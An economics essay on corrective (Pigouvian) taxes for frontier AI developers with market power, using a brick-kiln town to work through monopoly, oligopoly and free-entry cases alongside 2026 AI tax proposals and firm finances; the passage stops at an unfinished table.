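# Corrective Taxes on AI Developers That Race with Market Power

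## Corrective taxes, market power and the firms that build frontier AI

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms people who have no part in it. If a factory must pay for the harm that each tonne of its smoke does to its neighbours, it has a reason to make less smoke. Economists also call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who argued for it in 1920, and governments have since taxed tobacco and carbon emissions for this purpose. Some economists, lawyers and politicians now want to tax artificial intelligence (AI), and part of their case is Pigou's argument applied to the companies that build the most capable models, which keep the gains while everybody bears the risk of a disaster.

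The usual explanation of a corrective tax assumes a market of many small sellers, none big enough to move the price. In frontier AI, by contrast, a few developers (firms that build models at or near the highest current level of capability) sell to the whole world and race each other for a lead. Whether a tax designed for many small polluters still works for these firms depends on details that economists can ignore when there are many polluters.

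### When the tax works

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in its price. Smoke is an example of a harmful externality. The marginal external cost is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, and the textbook corrective tax charges that amount per unit.

Suppose many small kilns sell bricks in a town. A pallet costs any kiln $20 to make. Builders would take 100 pallets a day if bricks were free, and one fewer for each dollar on the price. A kiln that charges more than $20 loses its customers to another kiln, so the price settles at $20 and builders buy 80 pallets. But the smoke from each pallet does $30 of damage to people nearby, which brings its full cost to $50. The eightieth pallet is worth only $20 to its buyer, and every pallet after the fiftieth is worth less than its full cost. A tax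 of $30 a pallet raises the price to $50, so builders buy only the 50 pallets that are worth at least their full cost.

Without the tax, builders gain $3,200 a day in value above what they pay, and the market causes $2,400 of damage, for a net gain of $800. With the tax, the builders' gain falls to $1,250, the treasury collects $1,500 and the damage falls to $1,500. The net gain is then $1,250, the most that any tax per pallet can achieve.

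This result depends on the kilns having no market power, the ability to hold price above marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). The markup is the gap between price and marginal cost, with any tax counted as part of the cost. The kilns' markup is zero, so after the tax builders pay the full $50 that a pallet costs the town. A firm with market power charges more and sells less even before any tax. Its output may already be below the best level, after counting the harm from its smoke. In that case a tax equal to the harm makes things worse, as the economist James Buchanan showed in 1969.

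A corrective tax also has to fall on the harm itself or on something closely tied to it. Suppose a filter that costs $10 a pallet would remove all of a kiln's smoke. A kiln taxed on pallets has no reason to fit the filter, because its tax bill would stay the same. A tax on smoke would give every kiln a reason to fit one. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, Faivre and Cen (2026) advise that the base of a corrective tax, meaning the thing the tax counts, should be the harmful activity or its closest measurable proxy, and that the payer should still be able to reduce it.

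For the tax to work, firms also have to respond to cost. According to Faivre and Cen, a taxed firm can cut the activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices. Higher prices are how the brick tax works, because people buy fewer bricks when they are more expensive. The worry is that a firm will do none of these and treat the tax as a fee for carrying on. A kiln that tried this would go broke, but an AI firm with patient investors and a rival to beat might not.

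Somebody also has to know the $30. For smoke, medical evidence and house prices give a rough estimate. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the number is close to a guess. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 trillion. If one more large training run (the computation that produces a model) raises the chance of disaster by one in a million, the right tax on that run is $100 million. If it raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the right tax is $10 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to tell those two cases apart, and Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of frontier risks "inherently speculative".

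Faivre and Cen still count catastrophic risk as an externality, and on the main point they seem right. Developers capture the gains from frontier work, while the risk of losing control of a system, or of someone using it to build a bioweapon, spreads across society and future generations. When a firm decides whether to train or release a model, it considers only the part of that risk that would fall on the firm itself. Faivre and Cen also argue that fear of a catastrophe, and the response to that fear, harm society even if no catastrophe comes. This is a weaker basis for a tax. Fear rises with bad press and with developers' boasts about how powerful their models are, so a tax rate based on it could end up far out of line with the actual danger.

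### The firms that would pay

The number of frontier developers depends on how one defines the frontier, but even a generous count would barely exceed a dozen firms. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from their models. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build theirs alongside larger businesses, and a few Chinese companies trail them.

The two specialists lose money at very different rates. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) had reached $81 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's is less certain. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion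 in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to buying far more compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) than their current sales could pay for. OpenAI has commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Anthropic's come to roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's pre-listing filing. Together, these commitments are about twelve times the two firms' current annual sales. Investors cover much of the gap. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock-market listing, at a valuation of about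 $1.5 trillion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. The larger groups are raising money too, with Meta seeking up to $95 billion in new equity (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026).

So these firms may not respond to a tax the way a kiln operator does. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter and kept spending to stay in the race. A tax that added 10% to its compute bill would be one more expense for outsiders to fund, for as long as they are willing. Their willingness has limits, and OpenAI recently cut the size of its funding round and lowered the valuation it was asking for. A tax might therefore reduce the firm's access to money well before it affects prices.

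Frontier AI firms' losses don't show whether they have market power. A markup compares the price of one more unit with the cost of making it, and most of the cost of a frontier model comes before anyone uses it. A developer can therefore charge several times what it costs to answer a question and still lose billions on training the next model. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. This could be a sign of fierce competition, or it could as easily be a way for a seller with market power to attract budget customers without cutting the price for everyone else. Faivre and Cen lean towards market power, because training at the frontier takes scarce chips, energy, data and talent on a scale that smaller rivals can't match, which in their view may rule out a fully competitive market. But Anthropic's buyers have some bargaining power, since its five largest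 customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

Model development is only one of the industry's three tiers. Nvidia and AMD design chips, cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle put them in data centres and rent them out, and developers rent them to build models. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion in the developer Anthropic and also sell it computing systems. Google operates in all three tiers. A tax on purchases of compute would miss the computing that a company does in its own data centres. Faivre and Cen expect large firms to build their own data centres to avoid such a tax, and suggest a charge per unit on all data-centre use, including internal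 use.

Anthropic also differs from a kiln operator in its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its duty to profit is thus weaker than an ordinary company's, but this does not necessarily make it slower to develop AI. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. A tax theory that assumes firms seek only profit could therefore overestimate or underestimate Anthropic's speed.

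### What the proposals would tax

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts its taxes by what they fall on, from data centres and chips to the companies that sell models. Leaving aside the taxes on data-centre electricity and on job losses, the ideas that would reach frontier developers come down to five bases:

- A compute tax charges for the amount of calculation a firm runs, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs (single arithmetic steps on a chip).
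- A token tax charges for each token, the word-sized fragment of text that a model reads or writes, usually when a customer pays for it.
- A revenue tax takes a share of what a firm earns from AI products, whatever it spent to earn it.
- A profit tax takes a share of what remains after costs; a windfall version takes only the part above some normal return.
- An equity tax takes shares in the company, so that the state owns part of it.

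The industry's losses explain some of the interest in tokens and equity. A profit tax would collect little from OpenAI today. Accounting profit can also swing for reasons unrelated to building models. Anthropic reported a pre-tax loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it from revaluing financial instruments as its own valuation rose, while its operating loss was $693 million. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, proposed a token tax in May 2026 and promoted it as a tax that would work even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit, according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*.

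Casar's aim is to fund a jobs programme, and most of the other proposals are also meant to raise money for a particular use. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a bill whose token tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) presents the plans circulating in Congress as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts and pay residents from the resulting fund, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The academic proposals are similar. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose taxing inference (running a model once it exists) to address economic risks such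 as shrinking tax revenue, and contrast this with safety research's focus on what models can do. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) does classify a FLOP tax as Pigouvian, but the harm it addresses is wasteful computing rather than catastrophe.

The Sanders bill might still slow the race by accident. The state would also take half of any later share issue, which would make raising new money more expensive, and its representatives would vote on company boards.

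Faivre and Cen argue that when production itself causes irreversible harm, the tax belongs upstream, on production. A token tax falls on customers' use of a model and misses the training that made it, so a developer could race ahead on an unreleased model and owe nothing for it. A compute tax comes closer to targeting frontier risk, but it has the filter problem from the brick town, because it taxes a FLOP spent on testing a model for dangerous behaviour as much as a FLOP spent on making it more capable. Oddly, for the risks of very large models, Faivre and Cen pick excess-profit and windfall taxes, which they grant don't price any particular harm at the margin. In the brick town, this would be a tax on the kilns' profits, which does nothing about smoke. Such taxes are a defensible way to make the firms that gain most contribute to public costs, but they aren't corrective taxes.

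No government appears to tax frontier risk as such. The one enacted American tax that Faivre and Cen name is Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centres use. Members of Congress who worry about catastrophe have mostly proposed rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills from both parties that would require developers to follow a risk-based safety framework. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report on a revised FRONTIER Act with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to license AI companies includes fees, but they would pay for the regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Faivre and Cen treat funding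 oversight as a purpose of AI taxation separate from correcting harm and redistributing gains, and a fee for that purpose need only cover the regulator's costs, not match the harm.

Faivre and Cen argue for a tax, even though rules are already under discussion, partly for procedural reasons. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate to get past a filibuster, while a tax bill can go through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The November 2026 elections strengthened this argument somewhat, because Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, enough for reconciliation but too few to end a filibuster alone. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, has already released a draft tax on the gross receipts of data-centre services, as Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports.

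President Trump could still veto a tax passed through reconciliation, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need to override him. Senate rules also let opponents strike from a reconciliation bill any provision whose budget effect is merely incidental to another purpose. A tax meant mainly to raise revenue would be easier to defend under this rule than a corrective tax on dangerous training runs, because the better the corrective tax worked, the fewer runs there would be to tax.

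## Why taxing a monopolist's harm can lower welfare

Suppose one company buys every kiln in the brick town. A pallet still costs $20 to make, and builders still buy 100 pallets a day, minus one for each dollar of the price. With no rival to undercut it, the company charges the most profitable price, $60. It sells 40 pallets at a markup of $40 and makes $1,600 a day. At $59 it would sell one more pallet but make $1 less a day.

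The takeover halves output, so at $30 of smoke damage a pallet, total damage falls from $2,400 to $1,200 a day. Welfare, meaning the net gain to everyone in the town after subtracting the damage, is now $1,200 a day. With competing kilns, it was $800 without the tax and $1,250 with it, so the untaxed monopoly comes close to the best result. If the town charges the company the same $30 a pallet, the company raises its price to $75 and sells 25 pallets a day, and welfare falls to $937.50.

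### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan made the general argument in 1969. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling less than buyers would take at cost. A tax on each unit raises the firm's cost, so it sells even less. Each lost sale spares the neighbours some harm, but it also loses the value the buyer would have got from the unit above the cost of making it. If that lost value is greater than the harm avoided, the tax lowers welfare.

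The effect is stronger when the harm is smaller. Suppose the smoke does only $20 of damage a pallet. Without a tax, the company makes $1,600, builders gain $800 in value above what they pay, and the neighbours lose $800, so welfare is $1,600. With a $20 tax, the company sells 30 pallets at $70. Its profit falls to $900, the builders' gain falls to $450, the treasury collects $600 and the damage falls to $600, so welfare falls to $1,350. The ten pallets no longer sold were worth between $60 and $70 each to builders, and each would have cost the town only $40, including the smoke damage.

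The best output in this case is 60 pallets, but the company stops at 40. The town would have to pay the company $40 a pallet to reach 60, which would raise welfare to $1,800. The best policy is therefore a subsidy, even though it leads to more smoke as well as more bricks. Ivan Rudik's lecture notes, *6 non competitive output markets*, work through a similar case, in which a tax equal to the harm lowers welfare and the best policy is again a subsidy.

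Bolwig (1971), in *A Survey of the Economic Theory of Pollution*, classified Buchanan's result as a second-best problem and found a similar argument in a 1964 footnote by the economist Wellisz. A second-best tax is the best tax available when another distortion, here market power, stays uncorrected. Buchanan's result therefore assumes that the government does nothing else about the monopoly.

Another premise is that a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. In the $20 case the tax costs the company $700 and the builders $350, while the treasury gains $600 and the neighbours gain $200. If the town values a dollar of the owners' profit at less than about 64 cents, the tax is an improvement. Someone who thinks the owners of AI companies are already rich enough might therefore accept Buchanan's reasoning and still want the tax. But that is a reason to tax their profit, which could be done without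 shrinking sales.

The tax also has to reduce sales to lower welfare. Rudik shows that it does reduce the sales of a profit-maximising firm, as long as the demand curve isn't too sharply bowed. But it may not if the firm can't make enough to meet demand. If the kilns could bake only 30 pallets a day, the company would sell all 30 at $70, and a tax of up to $20 would change neither the price nor the smoke. It would only move money to the treasury. A developer short of chips could be in the same position, and then a modest tax on its sales would raise revenue without otherwise affecting welfare.

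### How large the tax should be

Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, gave the rule for a tax that allows for market power. The derivation needs the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. To sell one more unit, a monopolist has to lower its price a little for all its buyers, so the extra unit brings in less than its price, P. With an elasticity of ε, it brings in P − P/ε. The firm keeps selling until this equals its cost per unit, c, plus the tax, t:

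P − P/ε = c + t

The town wants sales to continue until the price equals the cost of a unit plus the harm it does, e:

P = c + e

Subtracting the firm's equation from the town's leaves P/ε = e − t, or

t = e − P/ε

The firm's equation also implies that P/ε equals the markup, P − (c + t), so the best tax is the marginal external cost minus the markup. If the markup is larger than that cost, the best tax is negative, which is a subsidy. With many competing sellers, the markup is zero and the best tax is the textbook one, equal to the marginal external cost.

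In the brick town, the company sells 40 − t/2 pallets under a tax of t, and the best output is 80 − e. Setting these equal gives a best tax of 2e − 80.

| Harm per pallet | Best tax | Welfare with no tax | Welfare with a tax equal to the harm | Welfare with the best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$40 (a subsidy) | $1,600 | $1,350 | $1,800 |
| $30 | −$20 (a subsidy) | $1,200 | $937.50 | $1,250 |
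| $40 | $0 | $800 | $600 | $800 |
| $50 | $20 | $400 | $337.50 | $450 |
| $60 | $40 | $0 | $150 | $200 |
| $70 | $60 | −$400 | $37.50 | $50 |
| $80 | $80 | −$800 | $0 | $0 |

At $40 of harm, the markup already cuts output by the right amount, so the town should not tax the company. Above $40, some tax is worth having, but the full tax cuts output too much, and it beats no tax only once the harm passes about $53. At $80, the town is better off with no bricks, and the full tax closes the kilns, so market power no longer matters. Reading Buchanan as showing that governments shouldn't tax polluting monopolies therefore fits only the upper rows of the table.

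The rule is harder to apply than it looks because it uses the company's markup after the tax. With $60 of harm, the town might subtract the current $40 markup and set a tax of $20. But the company absorbs half of any tax, so its markup would fall to $30, and the rule would then give a tax of $30. That higher tax would shrink the markup again. These adjustments converge on a tax of $40, which leaves a markup of $20.

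A regulator would rarely know demand well enough to calculate the best tax. In *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, Simpson (1995) suggests that the plain Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm, may be the best rule in practice, because the best tax can be above or below the harm depending on assumptions that a regulator can hardly check. That is reasonable for the kind of market he studied, with a few rival sellers. But with a single seller whose harm rises with its sales, the best tax is always below the harm, so a tax equal to the full harm is too high.

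How much the error matters depends on the size of the harm relative to the markup. With straight-line demand and constant cost, a full tax beats no tax when the harm is more than four-thirds of the markup the firm charges before the tax. The $20 of harm that called for a subsidy in the brick town would be well worth taxing if builders had good substitutes for bricks and the company could add only $10 to its cost. According to *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, a journal note that turned their analysis into a tax formula, Asch and Seneca found in 1976 that charging a monopolist for all of its harm can raise or lower welfare, depending on the harm relative to the price-cost margin. Goel and Hsieh (1997) came to a similar view in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, using a short-run model of a single market. They found that a corrective tax can still improve welfare when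 the distortion from monopoly is small.

The best evidence from a real market concerns sugary drinks. *Optimal Sin Taxation and Market Power* (O'Connell and Smith, 2024) estimates how British drinks companies set prices and how shoppers respond, to find the best sugar tax. The companies' markups lower the best rate, but by less when the calculation favours poorer households, because the profits go mainly to the rich. A government that ignored market power would get 40% less benefit from the tax than it could have, but the tax would still do good. Buchanan's argument holds in principle, but in this market the effect he described isn't strong enough to make the tax harmful.

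A tax on frontier AI could raise or lower welfare, depending on how much harm the sales cause. For a sense of scale, suppose that half of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion is markup, that demand is linear, and that the danger rises in proportion to sales. Those sales would then have to cause about $40 billion of expected harm a year for any tax on them to be worthwhile, and about $54 billion for a tax equal to the full harm to be better than no tax. For a disaster that costs $100 trillion, these figures correspond to yearly chances of about one in 2,500 and one in 1,850. Someone who thinks a leading developer's sales add one in a thousand to the yearly chance of disaster should therefore favour taxing them despite the developer's market power, while someone who thinks they add one in 100,000 should, on this argument alone, favour a subsidy.

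These cases can arise even when the harm is uncertain, because a town that wants to maximise expected welfare needs only the average harm. Suppose the town's scientists are 90% sure that the smoke does $20 of damage a pallet, but allow a 10% chance that it causes a slow disease and does $400. The average is $58, so the best policy is a tax of $36 a pallet, even though a subsidy of $40 would be best in the most likely case. A small chance of enormous harm alone can thus overturn Buchanan's result. The conclusion then depends on the chance of the disease, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were 5%, the average would be $39 and the best policy would be to do almost nothing.

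### When the firm can cut the harm without selling less

Buchanan's company can reduce its smoke only by baking fewer bricks. If it could also fit the filter from the previous section, which removes all of the smoke for $10 a pallet, a tax on the smoke could raise welfare. When the smoke does $30 of damage per pallet and the town taxes it at that rate, the company fits the filter, because $10 is less than $30. It then sells 35 pallets at $65, pays no tax and does no damage, and welfare rises from $1,200 to $1,837.50. A $30 tax on each pallet of bricks would still cut welfare to $937.50.

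Three years before Buchanan's article, Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, criticised economists, including Pigou, for taxing the product. He argued that this is a fundamental mistake except under restrictive conditions, and that the tax should fall on a factory's smoke or, in some circumstances, on the input that produces it. Of the taxes proposed for AI, a compute tax comes closest to a tax on such an input.

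The filter reduces Buchanan's problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the smoke does $12 of damage per pallet, a $12 tax still leads the company to fit the filter, and welfare is the same $1,837.50, compared with $1,920 without the tax. The filter costs nearly as much as the damage it prevents, and it raises the price of bricks that were already too expensive. But the full tax now does worse than no tax only when the harm is below about $14 per pallet, rather than about $53 without a filter.

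Most ways of reducing harm are less tidy than this filter. They get more expensive as the firm uses more of them, and the firm usually ends up cutting both its harm per unit and its sales. To find the best tax for such a firm, consider raising the rate slightly:

1. The firm removes a little more harm, which it does until removing one more unit costs as much as the tax. Each unit removed therefore saves the town the marginal external cost and uses up resources equal to the tax.
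2. The firm also sells a little less, and each lost sale costs the town the markup.
3. The rate is right when the net saving on harm equals the loss on sales.

Rearranged, the rule is

best tax = marginal external cost − markup × (sales lost per unit of harm removed)

If all the harm comes from output, as it did before the filter, the firm loses one sale for each unit of harm it removes, and the rule is the same as before. If it can remove harm with almost no loss of sales, the last term is close to zero and the best tax is close to the full harm. For example, if the harm is $30, the markup is $40, and the tax leads the company to sell one fewer pallet for every five pallets' worth of smoke it removes, the best tax is $30 minus a fifth of the $40 markup, or $22. The simpler rule would have given a subsidy. Simpson gives the same formula and credits it to Barnett and to Baumol and Oates, who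 included it in a 1988 book.

For a frontier developer, this ratio matters more than its market power over customers. Much of the danger may come from training or from the absence of safeguards, and a developer can change how it trains and add safeguards without raising its prices much. It could test a model for longer, or keep its most dangerous abilities from the public. Buchanan's objection to taxing the danger weakens as the cost of such measures falls. Slowing down also reduces the danger, but a developer in a race loses ground to its rivals as well as money.

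Market power among the firms that sell the filters also matters. According to *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry*, when polluters buy pollution control from specialised suppliers, the best tax differs from the harm in a way that depends on which side has more market power. Suppose a filter costs $10 to make and prevents $20 of damage, but the only firm that sells filters charges $25. With a smoke tax of $20, no polluter would fit one. A developer that depended on a few outside specialists for safety testing could face the same problem, and the best tax might then be higher than Barnett's rule implies.

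### When buyers pay different prices

Buchanan's monopolist sells too little because it charges everybody the same price, so lowering the price to win one more builder would mean lowering it for those who already pay more. If it could charge each builder the most he would pay, it would sell 80 pallets, the same number as the competing kilns. The last pallet would carry no markup, so the tax under Barnett's rule would equal the full harm. With harm of $30 per pallet, the company would then sell 50 pallets, and welfare would reach $1,250, as in the competitive town. The builders would gain nothing, because each would pay the most he was willing to.

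No company knows its customers that well, but AI developers can partly tailor their prices. They sell subscriptions at several levels, charge business customers by the token, and offer cheaper models to people who won't pay for the best one. Charging different prices doesn't always increase sales. If a monopolist already serves two groups, each with linear demand, letting it charge them different prices leaves its total sales unchanged. Sales grow when a lower price brings in customers who would otherwise buy nothing, which is presumably the purpose of a cheap model. A flat monthly fee can even push use above the best level, because a subscriber pays nothing extra for each question until reaching the plan's limit.

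When a developer charges several prices, Barnett's rule should use the markup on the sales that the tax would eliminate. A tax on AI use would probably drive away budget customers first, and the markup on their purchases may be small. In that case, a regulator who used the average markup from the developer's accounts would set the tax too low.

The welfare loss from the tax also depends on markups elsewhere in the economy. Bolwig pointed out that studies of a single industry usually assume the rest of the economy is in good order, though other industries may be monopolies too. If workers freed by the tax go on to make something else that sells far above cost, the town loses less than the company's markup on each missing pallet of bricks. Markups among the company's suppliers have the opposite effect. If $8 of the $20 cost of a pallet is really the clay seller's markup, the town loses $48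 on each missing pallet rather than $40. If chip designers and cloud companies sell well above cost, the case against taxing AI sales is likewise stronger than it looks from the developers' markups alone.

### Adding a second instrument

A single tax can't both clean up a brick monopolist's smoke and get it to sell enough bricks. Rudik explains this with the Tinbergen rule, under which a government needs as many policy instruments as there are distortions to correct. The standard pairing is a tax on harm at its full marginal external cost and a subsidy on output equal to the markup at the best level of output.

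In the town with the filter, the best output is 70 pallets. The town can reach it by combining a $30 tax on each pallet's worth of smoke with a $70 subsidy on each pallet sold. The company then fits the filter and sells 70 pallets at $30 each, and welfare is $2,450, compared with $1,837.50 under the smoke tax alone. But the subsidy costs the treasury $4,900 a day, all of which becomes company profit, and raises welfare by only $612.50. If raising each dollar through other taxes wastes more than 12.5 cents, the subsidy isn't worth paying. The town could recover most of the subsidy by charging the company a fixed fee to operate, which wouldn't affect how many pallets it sells. To set the fee, the town would have to know the company's profits fairly well.

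A price cap is cheaper for the treasury than the subsidy. Consider again the town without the filter, where the harm is $20 and a $20 tax did so much damage. If the town imposes that tax and also caps the price at $40, the company sells 60 pallets, which is the best output, and welfare is $1,800. The treasury collects $1,200, whereas the subsidy would have cost it $2,400. But a firm with a large upfront cost couldn't recover it under this cap, because the price would cover only its running costs and the tax. Frontier developers have such costs, so a cap this tight would end their investment.

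Applied to AI, the pairing would tax dangerous training and subsidise ordinary use. Casar's token tax does nearly the reverse. If developers have market power and most of the danger comes from training, it raises the price of AI for people who already pay too much. Some harm also comes from people using models for fraud or hacking, but this harm varies enormously between customers, and under a flat tax per token a hospital pays the same rate as a criminal.

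## Taxes on a few competing firms, with and without new entry

Frontier AI has several developers, and competition between them should shrink the markup that made a tax on the brick monopolist backfire. Suppose the town breaks the brick company into a few equal firms with one kiln each. Every morning, each firm decides how many pallets to bake, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles where builders will buy the whole amount. Economists call this a Cournot oligopoly, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838. The model suits industries in which firms fix their capacity first and then sell what they can produce, and AI developers do something similar when they commit to compute years ahead. If firms with identical kilns and plenty of capacity competed on price instead, two of them would be enough to bring the price down to $20.

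### How the best tax changes with the number of firms

When one of several kilns bakes another pallet, the price falls for all of them, but that kiln loses revenue only on its own sales. Together, the kilns therefore bake more than a monopolist would. Under a tax of t per pallet, each of n kilns sells (80 − t)/(n + 1) pallets. The best total for the town is still 80 − e, where e is the harm from each pallet. Setting n times each kiln's sales equal to that total gives

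t = ((n + 1)e − 80)/n

This is the monopoly rule when there is one kiln, and the best tax equals the harm when there are a great many. With three kilns and $20 of harm per pallet, the best tax is zero. Each kiln sells 20 pallets at $40, and the $20 markup in that price already holds total output at the best level of 60 pallets.

| Number of kilns | Price with no tax | Best tax when the harm is $20 | Harm above which a tax equal to the harm beats no tax |
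|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | −$40 (a subsidy) | $53 |
| 2 | $47 | −$10 (a subsidy) | $40 |
| 3 | $40 | $0 | $32 |
| 5 | $33 | $8 | $23 |
| 10 | $27 | $14 | $13 |

Three rival firms still have enough market power that a poorly set tax can reduce welfare. If the town charges three kilns the full $20, welfare falls from $1,800 to $1,687.50, a loss of $112.50. The same tax on the monopolist reduced welfare by $250.

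Competition also makes firms pass on more of a tax. A monopolist absorbs half of each dollar of tax, three kilns absorb a quarter, and ten absorb about nine cents. For a given markup, a full tax therefore cuts output more when there are more firms, so more harm is needed to justify the tax. The harm must exceed four-thirds of the untaxed markup for a monopolist, but 1.6 times the markup for three firms. The earlier calculation assumed that half of Anthropic's revenue is markup, and a full tax beat no tax once the expected harm passed about $54 billion a year. If Anthropic is one of three similar developers, the threshold is about $65 billion. Rivals make a full tax easier to justify by shrinking the markup, but a markup taken from a firm's accounts already reflects that effect.

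Real rivals also differ in cost. A tax can then help by moving production from a high-cost firm to a low-cost one, and Simpson's duopoly paper shows that the best tax may exceed the harm for this reason. This doesn't happen in the brick town. If one kiln makes pallets for $10 and the other for $30, a tax cuts each kiln's output by the same number of pallets, and the best tax is the same as if both had costs of $20. Simpson's result needs a feature the example lacks, such as a curved demand curve.

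*Efficiency Inducing Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists* studies a few firms whose emissions accumulate over time. It finds that the best tax per unit depends on how much pollution is already there, and that it can be a subsidy when there is little. Some AI harms may accumulate too, since nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public.

### When firms can enter and leave

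Now suppose that keeping a kiln open costs a fixed $400 a day and that anyone may open one. Three kilns open, and each sells 20 pallets a day at a markup of $20, which just covers its fixed cost. If a fourth opened, each kiln would sell 16 pallets at a markup of $16 and earn $256 a day before its fixed cost, so nobody opens it. With $20 of harm per pallet, welfare is the earlier $1,800 less three fixed costs of $400, or $600.

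If the town imposes a $20 tax, three kilns would earn only $225 each before fixed costs, so one closes. The other two sell 20 pallets each at $60 and again break even. The town loses 20 pallets that were together worth $200 more than they cost in production and smoke, but it saves the $400 a day spent on the third kiln. Welfare therefore rises to $800, whereas the same tax lowered welfare when the number of kilns couldn't change.

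The town had too many kilns even without counting the harm from smoke. The third kiln sold 20 pallets when it opened, but it took more than 13 of those sales from its rivals, so total sales rose by fewer than 7. The additional pallets were worth about $156 more than they cost to make, while the kiln's rent was $400. The third kiln still broke even because it earned the same profit on a sale taken from a rival as on a new one. Economists call this business stealing, where part of the entrant's gain is a rival's loss.

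*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) gives the general argument. In its model, each firm pays a set-up cost to enter and then competes, and a planner can limit the number of firms but can't control how they behave afterwards. Too many firms enter if the price is above marginal cost and each entrant causes the others to sell less. With straight-line demand and Cournot competition, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The waste is smaller than the number of extra firms might suggest, at 7.8% of the largest gain the market could produce when three firms would be best. If only whole firms are counted, entry can fall short of the best number, but never by more than one firm.

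Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the result that too many firms enter to cases where firms' average costs fall somewhat as they grow. They also found that too few firms enter when entry leads existing firms to sell more.

For frontier AI, excess entry would mean several developers each paying for huge training runs to reach much the same abilities. But the models aren't identical, and a customer may gain from having one that writes well and another that is better at mathematics. Mankiw and Whinston show that when variety is valuable, there can be too little entry instead, because an entrant that offers something new can't collect the full value of its product as profit. How much frontier models duplicate one another is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between office software and scientific research.

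### Why the best tax can equal the harm, or miss it on either side

In the brick town with free entry, the best tax is exactly the harm, provided the number of kilns can vary smoothly. This looks like a return to the competitive case, but the kilns still have market power. Consider what the town loses and saves when a small rise in the tax removes one pallet from the market:

- It loses the $20 markup, which is how much more the pallet was worth to its buyer than the kiln's cost and the tax together.
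- It saves a twentieth of a kiln's fixed cost, which is also $20, because every kiln still bakes 20 pallets and there are now fewer kilns.

Kilns keep opening until the markup only just covers the fixed cost, so the two amounts are equal and cancel. The town should therefore raise the tax until it equals the harm.

The cancelling depends on kilns staying the same size. In a Cournot market, a kiln's markup is its own sales times the slope of demand, the dollars by which one more pallet lowers the price. The kiln earns this markup on each pallet it sells, and entry stops when these earnings equal $400. Each kiln's sales are therefore the square root of (400 / slope). With straight-line demand the slope is always $1, so each kiln always sells 20 pallets.

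With concave demand, which gets flatter as sales fall, a tax leaves fewer but larger kilns. Fixed cost per pallet goes down, and this extra saving raises the best tax above the harm. With convex demand, which gets steeper as sales fall, the remaining kilns are smaller, fixed cost per pallet goes up, and the best tax is below the harm. The three demand curves below all produce the same market without a tax, with three kilns selling 60 pallets at $40.

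| Demand (P = price, Q = pallets sold) | Best tax when the harm is $20 | Pallets sold under that tax | Pallets per kiln |
|---|---|---|---|
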